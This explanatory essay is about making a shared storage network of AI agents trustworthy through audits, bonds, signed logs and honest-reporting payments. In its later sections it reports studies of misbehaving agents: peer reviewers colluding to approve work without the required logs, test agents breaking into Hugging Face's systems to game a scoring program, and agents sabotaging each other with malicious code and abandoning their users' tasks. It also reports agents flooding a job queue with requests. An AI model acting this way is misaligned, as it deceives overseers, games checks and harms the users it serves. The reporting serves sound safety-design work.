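A can check whether B still has the whole file by asking for a small sample of its pieces. If B has deleted a tenth of the file, asking for one piece has a 10% chance of exposing the deletion, and asking for 22 has a 90% chance. A has to choose the pieces unpredictably, or B could keep only the ones it expects A to ask for. If C holds a second copy, B could also delete its own copy and borrow pieces from C whenever A asks. A can prevent this by encrypting each copy with a different key.

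### The audit rate

Suppose the network checks each agent with probability q, the audit rate, in every round and permanently excludes any agent it catches refusing to store. Assume for now that the checks are never wrong.

An honest agent gets 2 per round, so its membership is worth V = 2 / (1 − δ), or 20 if δ is 0.9. An agent that refuses in this round gains 1, but with probability q it loses all its future rounds, which are worth δV. Refusing therefore doesn't pay if qδV ≥ 1, which means

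q ≥ (1 − δ) / (2δ)

The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to keep refusing until the network catches it.

| δ | Value of future rounds (δV) | Minimum audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.5% |

If δ is 1/3, the network has to check every agent in every round, and if δ is lower, even that is not enough to sustain cooperation. The threshold is the same as in the repeated game, where partners see every refusal.

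Audits also help deter agents from neglecting the shared index. An agent gains 0.97 by neglecting it, so at a δ of 0.9 the network needs an audit rate of about 5.4%. An audit identifies the agent responsible, so the network can exclude that agent without hurting the others.

These rates hold only if exclusion takes away the future rounds. An owner that can return under a new name loses only what it spends to re-enter, and one that was about to leave anyway loses nothing.

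### How large a bond should be

A bond can deter an agent that has no future in the network. If defecting gains an agent g and the network catches it with probability q, a bond of D deters it when qD ≥ g, or

D ≥ g / q

At an audit rate of 5%, deterring a defection that gains the agent 1 requires a bond of 20. If an agent caught defecting is also excluded, it loses both the bond and the value of future rounds. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a bond of 12 and future rounds worth 18, it would lose 30, so an audit rate of about 3.3% is enough.

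A larger bond allows fewer checks but locks up more money. If an agent gains g by defecting and is checked with probability q each round, the smallest bond that deters defection is g/q. If each check costs c and each unit of bond costs its owner i per round in lost interest, the total cost per round is qc + ig/q, which is lowest when q = √(ig/c). For example, if c is 0.01, i is 0.0001 and g is 1, the best audit rate is 10%, with a bond of 10. Checks and lost interest then each cost 0.001 per round. Checking every round, or only 1% of the time, would cost about five times as much in total.

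Mistakes are another reason to avoid very large bonds. Suppose an honest agent fails 2% of its checks by accident. With a bond of 20 and an audit rate of 5%, it loses the bond about once in 1,000 rounds. With a bond of 1,000 and an audit rate of 0.1%, it loses the bond about once in 50,000 rounds. The average loss is 0.02 per round in both cases, but few owners would accept even a small risk of losing 1,000 through no fault of their own.

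### When honest agents fail checks

Wrongful exclusion does more damage than an occasional fine. If an honest agent has a 1% chance per round of wrongful exclusion and δ is 0.9, its membership is worth

2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 18.3

instead of 20. In a network of 100 honest agents, about one would have to leave in every round. Membership that is worth less also deters less, so the minimum audit rate rises from 5.6% to 6.1%.

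The network can reduce these errors by waiting for several failures before expelling an agent. Suppose honest agents fail 2% of checks and cheats fail 30%. If the network expels agents after one failure, it will lose a third of its honest agents within 20 checks. If it waits for three failures out of 20, it will expel 0.7% of the honest agents and still catch 96% of the cheats. This assumes that failures are independent. A single power cut can make an honest agent fail three checks, so the network should spread its checks over time.

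Sometimes agents can tell that something went wrong but not who caused it. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price could mean that a firm has cheated by producing too much, or that demand is weak.

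In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. No firm cheats in equilibrium, and all the firms know this, yet price wars still occur whenever demand is weak enough. The firms carry out these price wars because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame the low price on demand.

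The same reasoning applies to two storage agents that rely on a shared alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off in 5% of rounds when both agents store and in 50% when one refuses, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. After an alarm, both refuse for a fixed number of rounds. Refusing at any other time raises an agent's payoff by 1, so the expected future loss from refusing must be at least 1 to deter it.

| Length of punishment | Value of membership if both store | Expected future loss from refusing once |
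|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 19.1 | 0.78 |
| 2 rounds | 18.4 | 1.42 |
| Permanent | 13.8 | 5.59 |

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter refusal, but one is not. Permanent punishment also works, but a false alarm eventually ends every partnership, so honest agents lose about 31% of the value of their membership, which would be 20 without false alarms.

People adjust to noise in a similar way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, usually with a known chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. When that chance was one in eight and the payoffs could support cooperation, players cooperated 63–77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The successful strategies in the noisy games did not retaliate against a first defection,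 and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the study.

Leniency can be exploited, though. An agent that retaliates only after two refusals in a row never punishes a partner that refuses every second round. That partner averages 2.5 per round, while the lenient agent averages 0.5. Counting refusals over a longer period prevents this.

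*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares two ways to make tit for tat work better when agents sometimes defect by mistake. A generous version leaves some defections unpunished, and it does very well against partners that have not adapted to noise. Against partners that have adapted, a contrite version restores cooperation faster. A contrite agent that defected by mistake accepts its partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn. Contrition suits storage agents, because an agent usually knows when its own disk has crashed and can therefore tell that its defection was a mistake.

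Language models may not forgive readily without such a rule. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, for models as well as people. The storage network can implement its forgiveness rule in conventional software, so that the rule doesn't depend on which model an owner has chosen.

### Neighbours as monitors

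Ad hoc wireless networks are an early example of machines monitoring each other. Devices in these networks pass on each other's data packets because there is no central base station. A selfish device can agree to forward packets and then drop them to save its battery.

*Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) describes how nodes in a wireless network can detect neighbours that fail to forward packets. After node A gives node B a packet for node C, A listens for B's transmission, which it can overhear because radio signals travel in all directions. If B fails to forward packets too often, A reports B to the sender, which then chooses routes that avoid B.

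In simulations of 50 devices, up to 40% of them dropped everything they had agreed to forward. The method increased the amount of data delivered by 17% when the devices moved moderately and by 27% when they moved constantly. A major drawback was the extra traffic from senders searching for new routes. The ratio of routing messages to data transmissions rose from 9% to 17% with moderate movement and from 12% to 24% with constant movement.

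The monitors also produced many false reports. With no misbehaving devices, they averaged 111 false reports per 200-second run when the devices moved constantly, and 39 when they paused between moves. A could falsely report B if two signals collided while A was listening, or if B moved out of A's range before forwarding the packet.

These errors barely affected deliveries, because the accused devices were often badly placed anyway and the network only routed traffic around them. If the network had expelled every accused device, the same error rate would have destroyed it. A weak penalty makes unreliable monitoring tolerable, but this one also rewarded selfishness, because a device that dropped packets no longer had to carry other devices' traffic and could still send its own.

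The monitors also missed some misconduct. B could transmit strongly enough to reach A but too weakly to reach C, although only a malicious device would do this because it would save B nothing. A selfish device could instead drop packets at a rate just below the threshold for an accusation, but Marti and colleagues point out that the threshold still forces it to provide a minimum level of service.

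*Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks* (Bansal and Baker, 2003) proposed a stronger penalty in a system called OCEAN, where each device rates only the neighbours it deals with directly. A neighbour gains 1 point when it forwards a packet and loses 2 when it doesn't. If its score falls to about −40, the device avoids it and rejects all its traffic. After a fixed time the neighbour gets another chance, but its score stays low so that the device can quickly reject it again. Under this scoring, a neighbour that drops slightly less than a third of its packets can avoid punishment indefinitely.

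OCEAN ignores what other devices report because reports can be false. It also ignores what a device overhears between two neighbours. If B refuses to forward C's packet, a device that overhears this cannot tell whether B is being selfish or punishing C for an earlier refusal.

Bansal and Baker compared OCEAN with a version in which devices broadcast their accusations. Broadcasting worked better when devices moved quickly and required a lot of evidence before making an accusation, since a device could receive reports about neighbours it had never encountered. When devices made accusations on little evidence, OCEAN did better because its mistakes did not spread to other devices. With each system at its best settings, OCEAN could deliver more data.

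It did not punish defectors effectively, because devices that dropped packets could still get most of their own data through by finding neighbours that had not yet caught them. Agents in the storage network can attach evidence to an accusation, so they have less need to rely on local knowledge.

### Logs that prove misconduct

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, show how signatures can turn many accusations into proofs. Each machine has a unique key and a small group of other machines, called witnesses, that audit it. The system works as follows:

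1. Each machine records every message it sends or receives in a log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one.
2. When B sends a message, it signs the latest hash in its log. This commits B to everything it has recorded so far. The recipient's acknowledgement commits the recipient in the same way.
3. Recipients pass B's signed hashes to B's witnesses. If B keeps one log to show A and another to show C, the hashes won't fit into a single chain, and the witnesses can prove that B has cheated.
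4. The witnesses run a correct copy of B's program on the inputs in its log. If the program's outputs differ from those that B recorded, the log and the signed hash are proof that B broke the protocol.

PeerReview treats silence differently from a false message. Machines consider another machine "exposed" if they have proof against it, and "suspected" if it has failed to answer. Honest machines stop dealing with a suspected machine only until it responds, since a slow connection may have caused the silence. A machine that follows the protocol can clear itself of suspicion by answering, and nobody can produce a proof against it.

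If B has deleted A's backup, it can either send the wrong data under its own signature and be exposed, or not respond and lose its partners. Authentication gives A evidence that third parties can check and protects B from false accusations, but it doesn't reveal the deletion by itself.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on a video-streaming network with 100 clients, one of which refused to pass on video. When the freeloader ignored its witnesses, the others cut it off. When it forwarded video only after a challenge, it still received most of the stream on time, but it had to send more data than an honest client.

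The guarantee holds only if each machine is honest or has at least one honest witness. If 20 of the 100 storage agents are faulty and the network assigns witnesses at random, six witnesses per agent keep the chance that any agent has only faulty witnesses below 1%. If 40 agents run the same faulty model, each agent needs 11 witnesses. The designer can reduce this number by choosing witnesses that run different models.

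Witnesses can enforce only what the protocol requires. In one of Haeberlen and colleagues' examples, a storage system lets users declare how much space they will contribute. If zero is a valid answer, a user who contributes nothing breaks no rule, so the protocol has to set a minimum before anyone can prove a violation.

Witnesses also need to reproduce a machine's behaviour exactly, which is difficult when the machine runs a language model. One solution is to record the model's decisions as inputs to a conventional program that does the storing, signing and answering. The witnesses can then check whether that program followed the rules, but not whether the model's decisions were sensible.

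### Forfeited deposits

Ethereum, a public blockchain, combines signed evidence with bonds. Under its proof-of-stake system, participants called validators deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, then propose and vote on blocks of transactions. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator that misses certain votes loses as much as it would have earned by casting them. A validator that signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or casts contradictory votes, faces a heavier penalty called slashing.

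Slashing immediately destroys 0.0078125 ether of a 32-ether deposit and starts a removal process that lasts 36 days. On day 18, the validator pays a further penalty that depends on how many others were slashed around the same time. The formula in eth2book.info's *Slashing* sets the fraction of the deposit lost at three times the slashed validators' share of all deposits. Each would lose roughly 30% of its deposit if together they held 10% of the total, and all of it if they held a third.

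The reasoning is that a single violation is probably an accident, whereas an attack needs many validators. The record so far supports the claim about accidents. As far as eth2book.info could determine by January 2026, all but one of Ethereum's slashings happened because operators ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The record can't show how many attacks the threat of slashing has prevented.

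The same rule would be risky for AI agents. If a faulty update made 40 of the 100 storage agents sign contradictory receipts, all 40 would lose their entire bonds, even though their owners had not conspired. The threat would encourage owners to avoid the most popular model, which would make the network more robust. But few owners could predict a fault in a model someone else built, so the network should cap the penalty unless there is evidence of coordination.

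A penalty also fails if the offender can withdraw its deposit before the penalty takes effect. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) describes an attacker that borrows a deposit, breaks the rules, withdraws the deposit and repays the loan. This can happen when a blockchain holds the deposits that protect it, because an attacker who subverts the blockchain can interfere with the penalty. *Aegis* (2024), which keeps deposits on a separate blockchain, proves that violators pay the penalty as long as withdrawals take long enough.

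The storage network should therefore keep its bonds outside the groups of 25 whose votes they protect. When B leaves, the network can hold B's bond until A has recovered its file or a deadline has passed. Without the deadline, A could refuse to confirm the recovery unless B gave it a share of the bond.

### From admission to repeated checks

Company networks have also moved away from a single check at admission. Traditionally, a firewall blocked outsiders, but a machine inside could reach many of the others, so an intruder with one stolen password could move from machine to machine.

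NIST's zero trust architecture, published in 2020, does not treat a machine as trusted just because of its location in the network. When a user or program asks for a resource, a policy engine decides whether to grant access, and a separate component enforces the decision. The engine can consider the requester's identity, the state of its device and its recent behaviour. It grants access to one resource for one session, with no more permission than the task needs.

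Repeated checks are even more useful for AI agents than for employees, because an owner can change an agent's prompt between two requests. The latest version of MCP moves toward this by including the client program's identity in every request. But zero trust mainly controls what a participant can access. It can stop B from reading C's files, but B doesn't need anyone's permission to delete A's backup from its own disk, so the storage network also has to check whether B is doing what it promised.

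*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. It models users who repeatedly decide whether to use an AI system, and developers who can save money by making it unsafe. One kind of user checks every round until the developer has behaved safely several times in a row, then checks only occasionally. If this user finds a violation, it goes back to checking every round.

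The model has three long-run outcomes: users avoid unsafe systems, they widely adopt unsafe systems, or they widely adopt safe ones. The third outcome occurs only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is not too burdensome for users to do at least occasionally.

A storage agent could do the same by checking a new partner in each of the first 10 rounds and then 6% of the time, making about 15 checks over 100 rounds instead of 100. However, each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe, while a storage partner could behave well for 10 rounds and then defect. The later audit rate must therefore be high enough to deter defection on its own, at least 5.6% if δ is 0.9.

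### The price of monitoring, and who monitors the monitors

Monitoring takes computing power that could have gone to the service. In tests by Haeberlen and colleagues, file servers that each had two witnesses handled about a third as many requests as servers without PeerReview, because every server also had to repeat the work of two others. In an email network with five witnesses per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

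Delaying audits until quiet periods restored almost all of the file servers' speed during short bursts of requests, but it also gives a cheat longer to benefit before anyone notices. A delay of a few hours matters little for backups, since an owner rarely needs a file on the day a partner deletes it.

How much privacy B loses depends on what the monitor has to see. When A asks B for a piece of A's own encrypted file, A learns almost nothing about B. A witness that reads B's whole log learns who B's partners are and when B is online, and the log of a language-model agent might also contain its owner's instructions. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving sensitive functions out of the part that witnesses check. In their email network, witnesses audited the storage layer, which handled only encrypted messages.

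The monitors need a reason to do their work. A has a reason to check its own backup, because early warning gives it time to make another copy. Auditing the index or another machine's log is a public good, so selfish agents need some other reward for doing it.

Auditors paid only for the violations they find have little reason to keep checking once violations become rare. If a check costs an auditor 0.01 and a discovery earns it 1, checking pays only while at least 1% of checks find something. Successful deterrence would therefore lead auditors to stop checking, and defection would return. The network can avoid this by secretly planting failures in 2% of checks. An auditor then earns an average of 0.02 per check even if every other agent is honest, and the network can dismiss auditors that miss the planted failures.

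Ethereum has not fully solved this problem either. A validator earns a reward for including evidence of a violation in a block, but it can copy that evidence from whoever found it, so the network doesn't pay the finder separately. According to eth2book.info, volunteers have been enough to find violations so far, and a single volunteer is sufficient in practice.

Anyone can verify two contradictory signed messages or a proof from a PeerReview witness, so nobody has to trust the person who reports them. A dishonest monitor can hide such evidence but can't forge it, so one honest monitor is enough to expose it. When a report rests on an auditor's judgement, for example about whether an excuse was genuine, the other participants have to trust the auditor, and two auditors may simply approve each other's work.

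## Dealing with deception between agents

A storage agent can lie about facts, its own abilities or another agent's conduct. It might claim that A's file is intact when it isn't, promise to restore 50 GB within an hour when it can't, or say that D ignored a request that D answered. Authentication shows only who made the claim, so catching the lie depends on logs and audits.

| Lie about | What signed logs can show | What an audit can show |
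|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as whether a file is intact | Whether the agent told different partners different things | Whether the file is there now |
| The agent's own abilities | How it performed in the past | How it performs in a test, which may be better than under a full load |
| Another agent's conduct | Whether the accused agent signed a reply | Whether the accused agent responds now, but not whether it did yesterday |

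Lies about facts are the easiest to deter, because someone can usually check them. *Enforcing Honesty in Assured Information Sharing within a Distributed System* (Layfield, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham) analyses parties that trade data and can spend resources to verify what they receive. A party that catches a partner lying never trades with it again. As with random audits of storage, this makes telling the truth an equilibrium if future trade is likely enough, and it needs no central authority.

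Other agents' reports can help expose false claims about ability. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) distinguishes hidden quality, which is the same for every customer, from conduct, which a provider can vary between customers. If D's disk is slow, it is slow for everyone, so the network can compare reports from several partners. But D could serve A well and ignore B, and their reports would then conflict even though both were honest.

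### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested how well its Claude models compare sources. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, such as the speed of one route, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

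The researchers compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. A single contradiction isn't enough because it shows that one of the two scouts is wrong but not which one.

As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to as low as 0.62. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies than older ones did.

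People detect lies in single statements barely better than chance, so their habit of comparing overlapping reports is a better one for agents to copy. However, the test had only one liar. If two of four scouts told the same lie about a route, the listener could not tell from those reports which pair to believe. The storage network can create overlap by having at least three agents check each partner, but the checkers need different owners because one owner can easily create several fake reviewers.

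### The cost of suspicion

In a second Anthropic experiment, called a hidden-profile test, groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

In 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For the group to succeed, agents with decisive private facts had to recognise that those facts were decisive, and the other agents had to believe them despite the apparent consensus.

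Making agents more suspicious in general would help them in the scout test but hurt them in this one. It is more useful to distinguish claims that others contradict from claims that others can't confirm. The lying scout's reports eventually contradict those of honest scouts, but a decisive fact that only one agent knows may contradict nothing. If only B reports that D returned a corrupted file, the network should request D's signed reply from B rather than dismiss the report because 20 other partners have had no trouble.

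### Paying for honest reports

Agents also need a reason to tell the truth about each other. Jurca and Faltings point out in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* (2003) that any report helps the reporter's competitors. Praising another agent slightly lowers the reporter's relative standing, and falsely accusing one raises it.

In one scheme, brokers sell reputation information and pay for a report only if it matches the next report on the same agent. In a simulation of 10,000 trading agents, 1% of which lied, the liars ended up with less money than the truthful agents.

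The reputation scheme relies on most reporters being honest. If half of them always reverse the truth, every agent's reputation drifts to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and becomes useless. If more than half do, cheats look better than cooperators. Liars that always give negative reports do less damage, because they lower everyone's reputation but still leave cooperators ranked above cheats.

Paying agents when their reports agree also discourages them from reporting rare failures. If D is known to pass nine out of ten checks and A sees it fail, A should still expect the next reporter to see it pass, so A can expect to earn more by hiding the failure. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one.

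One solution is to pay each reporter for how well its report predicts someone else's. The system uses the first report to estimate the probability that the second reporter will say "good" or "bad". It then pays the first reporter according to the probability it assigned to the second reporter's actual answer. One standard formula uses the natural logarithm of that probability.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to report a good one with probability 54%, so rewarding agreement between their reports would encourage lying. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a lie −0.75. The lie scores lower because it makes the system's predicted probability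 of a good next report too high. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentives.

### Two agents report on a third

An example from Jurca and Faltings's 2009 paper, originally about a plumber, also works for storage. Suppose A and B each check D once and report separately. D is reliable with probability 80%. Reliable agents pass 90% of checks and unreliable ones pass 15%. The network pays A only if its report matches B's: 1.54 if both say "passed" and 2.62 if both say "failed". The payment for "failed" is higher because failures are rarer. If B is honest, A's average payment is:

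| | A reports "passed" | A reports "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| **A saw D pass** | 0.87 × 1.54 = 1.34 | 0.13 × 2.62 = 0.34 |
| **A saw D fail** | 0.39 × 1.54 = 0.60 | 0.61 × 2.62 = 1.60 |

The chance that B sees D pass is 87% if A saw it pass and 39% if A saw it fail. Honest reporting earns 1 more than lying in both cases, and an honest reporter earns about 1.40 on average.

Now suppose A and B agree always to report "failed". Their reports match every time, so each earns 2.62 without checking anything, and D may lose its bond even though it did nothing wrong. Always reporting "passed" would earn them 1.54 each, also more than they would earn by reporting honestly. The collusion is an equilibrium too, because a report that doesn't match earns nothing, so neither agent gains by breaking the agreement.

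Reporters may be able to coordinate without communicating. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays and could all base their grades on length, which takes almost no effort to see. They prove that when such a signal is available, no general-purpose scheme that compares only the participants' reports can guarantee that honesty brings the highest reward. Storage agents that run the same model might similarly all base their reports on, for instance, the tone of D's messages.

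Jurca and Faltings reduce the rewards of collusion by comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one match. Even a good agent fails occasionally, so honest reports are rarely unanimous for long. This method cannot work if one owner controls all the reporters. Miller and colleagues suggest that the system wait until everyone has reported, then choose at random whose reports to compare.

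Gao and colleagues favour a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks some of the reports. An agent earns a reward for agreeing with the evaluator if its report is checked, and receives a fixed payment if it is not. Other agents' reports do not affect its payment, so it gains nothing by coordinating with them. The scheme also needs fewer trusted checks than the combinations of checks and peer comparison that they examined.

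Suppose that a quarter of files are missing, A spends 0.01 to check one, and the network verifies 5% of reports. If A reports every file as present without looking, it will be right 75% of the time. Looking therefore adds 25 percentage points to its chance of agreeing with a trusted check. A reward of R makes looking worthwhile if

0.05 × 0.25 × R ≥ 0.01

so R must be at least 0.8. If only 1% of files were missing, R would have to be at least 20. Planting some failures deliberately, as in the payment scheme for auditors, keeps the necessary reward small.

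Trusted checks aren't always available for language models' answers, especially on hard questions. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore scored models by how much each one's answer helped a small model predict the others' answers. When they asked a small model to judge answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The prediction scores still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, but they assume that each participant knows only its own answer. This assumption excludes the shared, irrelevant signals that Gao and colleagues describe.

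### Approving work without the evidence

Agents that check each other can also start colluding without any plan to cheat. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same set-up, in which two agents work together for ten episodes and remember what happened in earlier ones. Each episode has four steps:

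1. Each agent completes a task, such as looking for a bug in a piece of code. A log records its use of software tools.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. The agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflects whether the work was right. Each then writes a private note for later episodes.

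The logs are thousands of characters long, so they never fit into the messages, and an agent that follows the rules has to reject the work every time. But the work is usually correct. If it is correct 87% of the time, as it was for the model that Luo and colleagues trained, an agent earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict by accepting blindly and 1.3 by following the rules.

The Polish news report *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* (Rzeczpospolita) gives Shi and colleagues' overall results for ten models. In 94% of runs, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once. This became the norm in 79% of runs and happened in 66% of all episodes. Most of the accepted work was correct, but each acceptance implied a check that had not taken place.

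Pairs arrived at this in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually agreed on it openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often took the risk first and the other followed after seeing it rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly came to the same conclusion independently.

Surprisingly, the collusion rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of accuracy. *Rzeczpospolita* takes this to mean that the agents broke the rules only when they could justify it as helping to judge the work correctly. If that is right, an incentive that looks reasonable can lead to more rule-breaking than an obvious bribe. However, the result is for only one model.

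### Why the habit is hard to break

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents collude in this game, saved their histories, and then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
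| Each unverified acceptance loses 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, and rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent and stopping the rewards also ended joint acceptance, but only because the replacements always followed the rule. The remaining agents still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of their verdicts, depending on the model.

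These agents could see their entire history, and they may behave differently if they keep only summaries. For the storage network, the results suggest that lowering a reward or expelling one offender may not end a bad practice, because the other agents can continue it. For GPT-6-Luna, the explicit message worked much better than the unexplained penalty, so a fine should at least come with an explanation.

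### Training agents to judge by evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the behaviour out of a model, Qwen3.6-27B. Their method, PROVE, rewards each verdict during training according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log received, work correct** | +1 | −1 |
| **Complete log received, work faulty** | −1 | +1 |
| **No complete log** | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting the work is better than accepting it, however likely it is to be correct. Penalising only the acceptance of faulty work doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. If 87% of the work is correct, blind acceptance scores higher on average than rejection unless λ is above about 11. If 99% is correct, λ has to be above 196, so the penalty would have to grow as the agents became better at their work.

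The model trained on 192 interactions of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original points and feedback, which marked them wrong whenever they rejected correct work. PROVE also rewarded them for doing their own tasks correctly, because an earlier version that trained them only to check work made them worse at those tasks.

On ten new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Their success rate at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. They still accepted 92% of work when the complete log arrived, so they had not learned to reject everything. The effect also persisted with a reworded rule and with a different message limit.

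A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. Being paired with a trained agent barely changed how often the untrained partner accepted.

PROVE needs a way to verify, outside the agents' control, that the evidence arrived, and it doesn't cover rules that require judgement. Luo and colleagues tested it in only one environment. In the storage network, each owner also chooses its own model and could avoid a trained one. But the network can use the same table to set auditors' pay, which applies to every owner, whichever model they choose.

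### Rules that honest agents can follow

Cahyono also tried removing the cause of the collusion by telling agents that complete logs would now fit into the messages. When Cahyono made one agent's work faulty, agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases, even though no one had caught or punished them.

When agents can't satisfy a rule honestly, they share a reason to break it. Luo and colleagues mention a more serious case from July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI security test jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that the agents were trying to get the test's scoring program to mark unsolvable tasks as passed.

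Training agents to obey an impossible rule isn't enough either. In the message-limited game, perfectly obedient agents would reject all the work, including the 87% that was correct, so the designer couldn't use their verdicts to judge the work's quality.

The storage network could make the same mistake by requiring auditors to read a whole backup before approving it. Few auditors would have the bandwidth, and those that approved a backup without reading it would usually be right. Auditors could follow a rule that asks them to check a small random sample of pieces. The protocol should also let them answer "not checked" and receive a small fixed payment, so that an auditor whose connection fails doesn't have to choose between accusing an honest agent and vouching for a file it hasn't seen. If "not checked" becomes common among auditors with different owners, the designer should find out whether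 the rule is possible to follow before looking for cheats.

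## Testing the design with the agents that will use it

A proof that a protocol is an equilibrium covers only the game the designer wrote down, and it assumes that players choose their best available strategy. A language-model agent might misread the rules, pick up a bad habit from another agent, or find an action the designer left out of the game. The designer has to run the protocol with real agents to find out whether any of this happens.

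The agents also have to be tested together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. In several incidents in 2026, agents coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, include hardly any tests of groups. The designer of a shared network therefore can't rely on the developers to have tested how agents behave together.

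### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same codebase and told each to translate it into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Over the next four hours, agents built on every model tested came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, in some cases with self-replicating malicious code.

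Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and recorded whether each conflict ended by force (one agent locking the others out), by all but one agent giving up, by a truce, or not at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

These outcomes don't show that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and only later restored their access and made peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to settle the matter by comparing the speed of their versions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' tasks, so even a peaceful ending left two of the three users without what they had asked for.

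A similar conflict could arise in the storage network if an owner told one agent to free up disk space and another to keep every partner's backup. A test should include pairs of agents with conflicting instructions like these. It should also record what the agents do before they agree, since a partner could lose a file in that time.

### Copies that err together

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by running a program that sent requests up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this might have caused no trouble, so a test of one agent could have missed the problem.

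Anthropic also had copies of an agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The copies all settled on the same strategy, but instead of cooperating they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Such copies are also poor checks on each other. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small open-weight models that bet on the answers to factual questions. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent agents:

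N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

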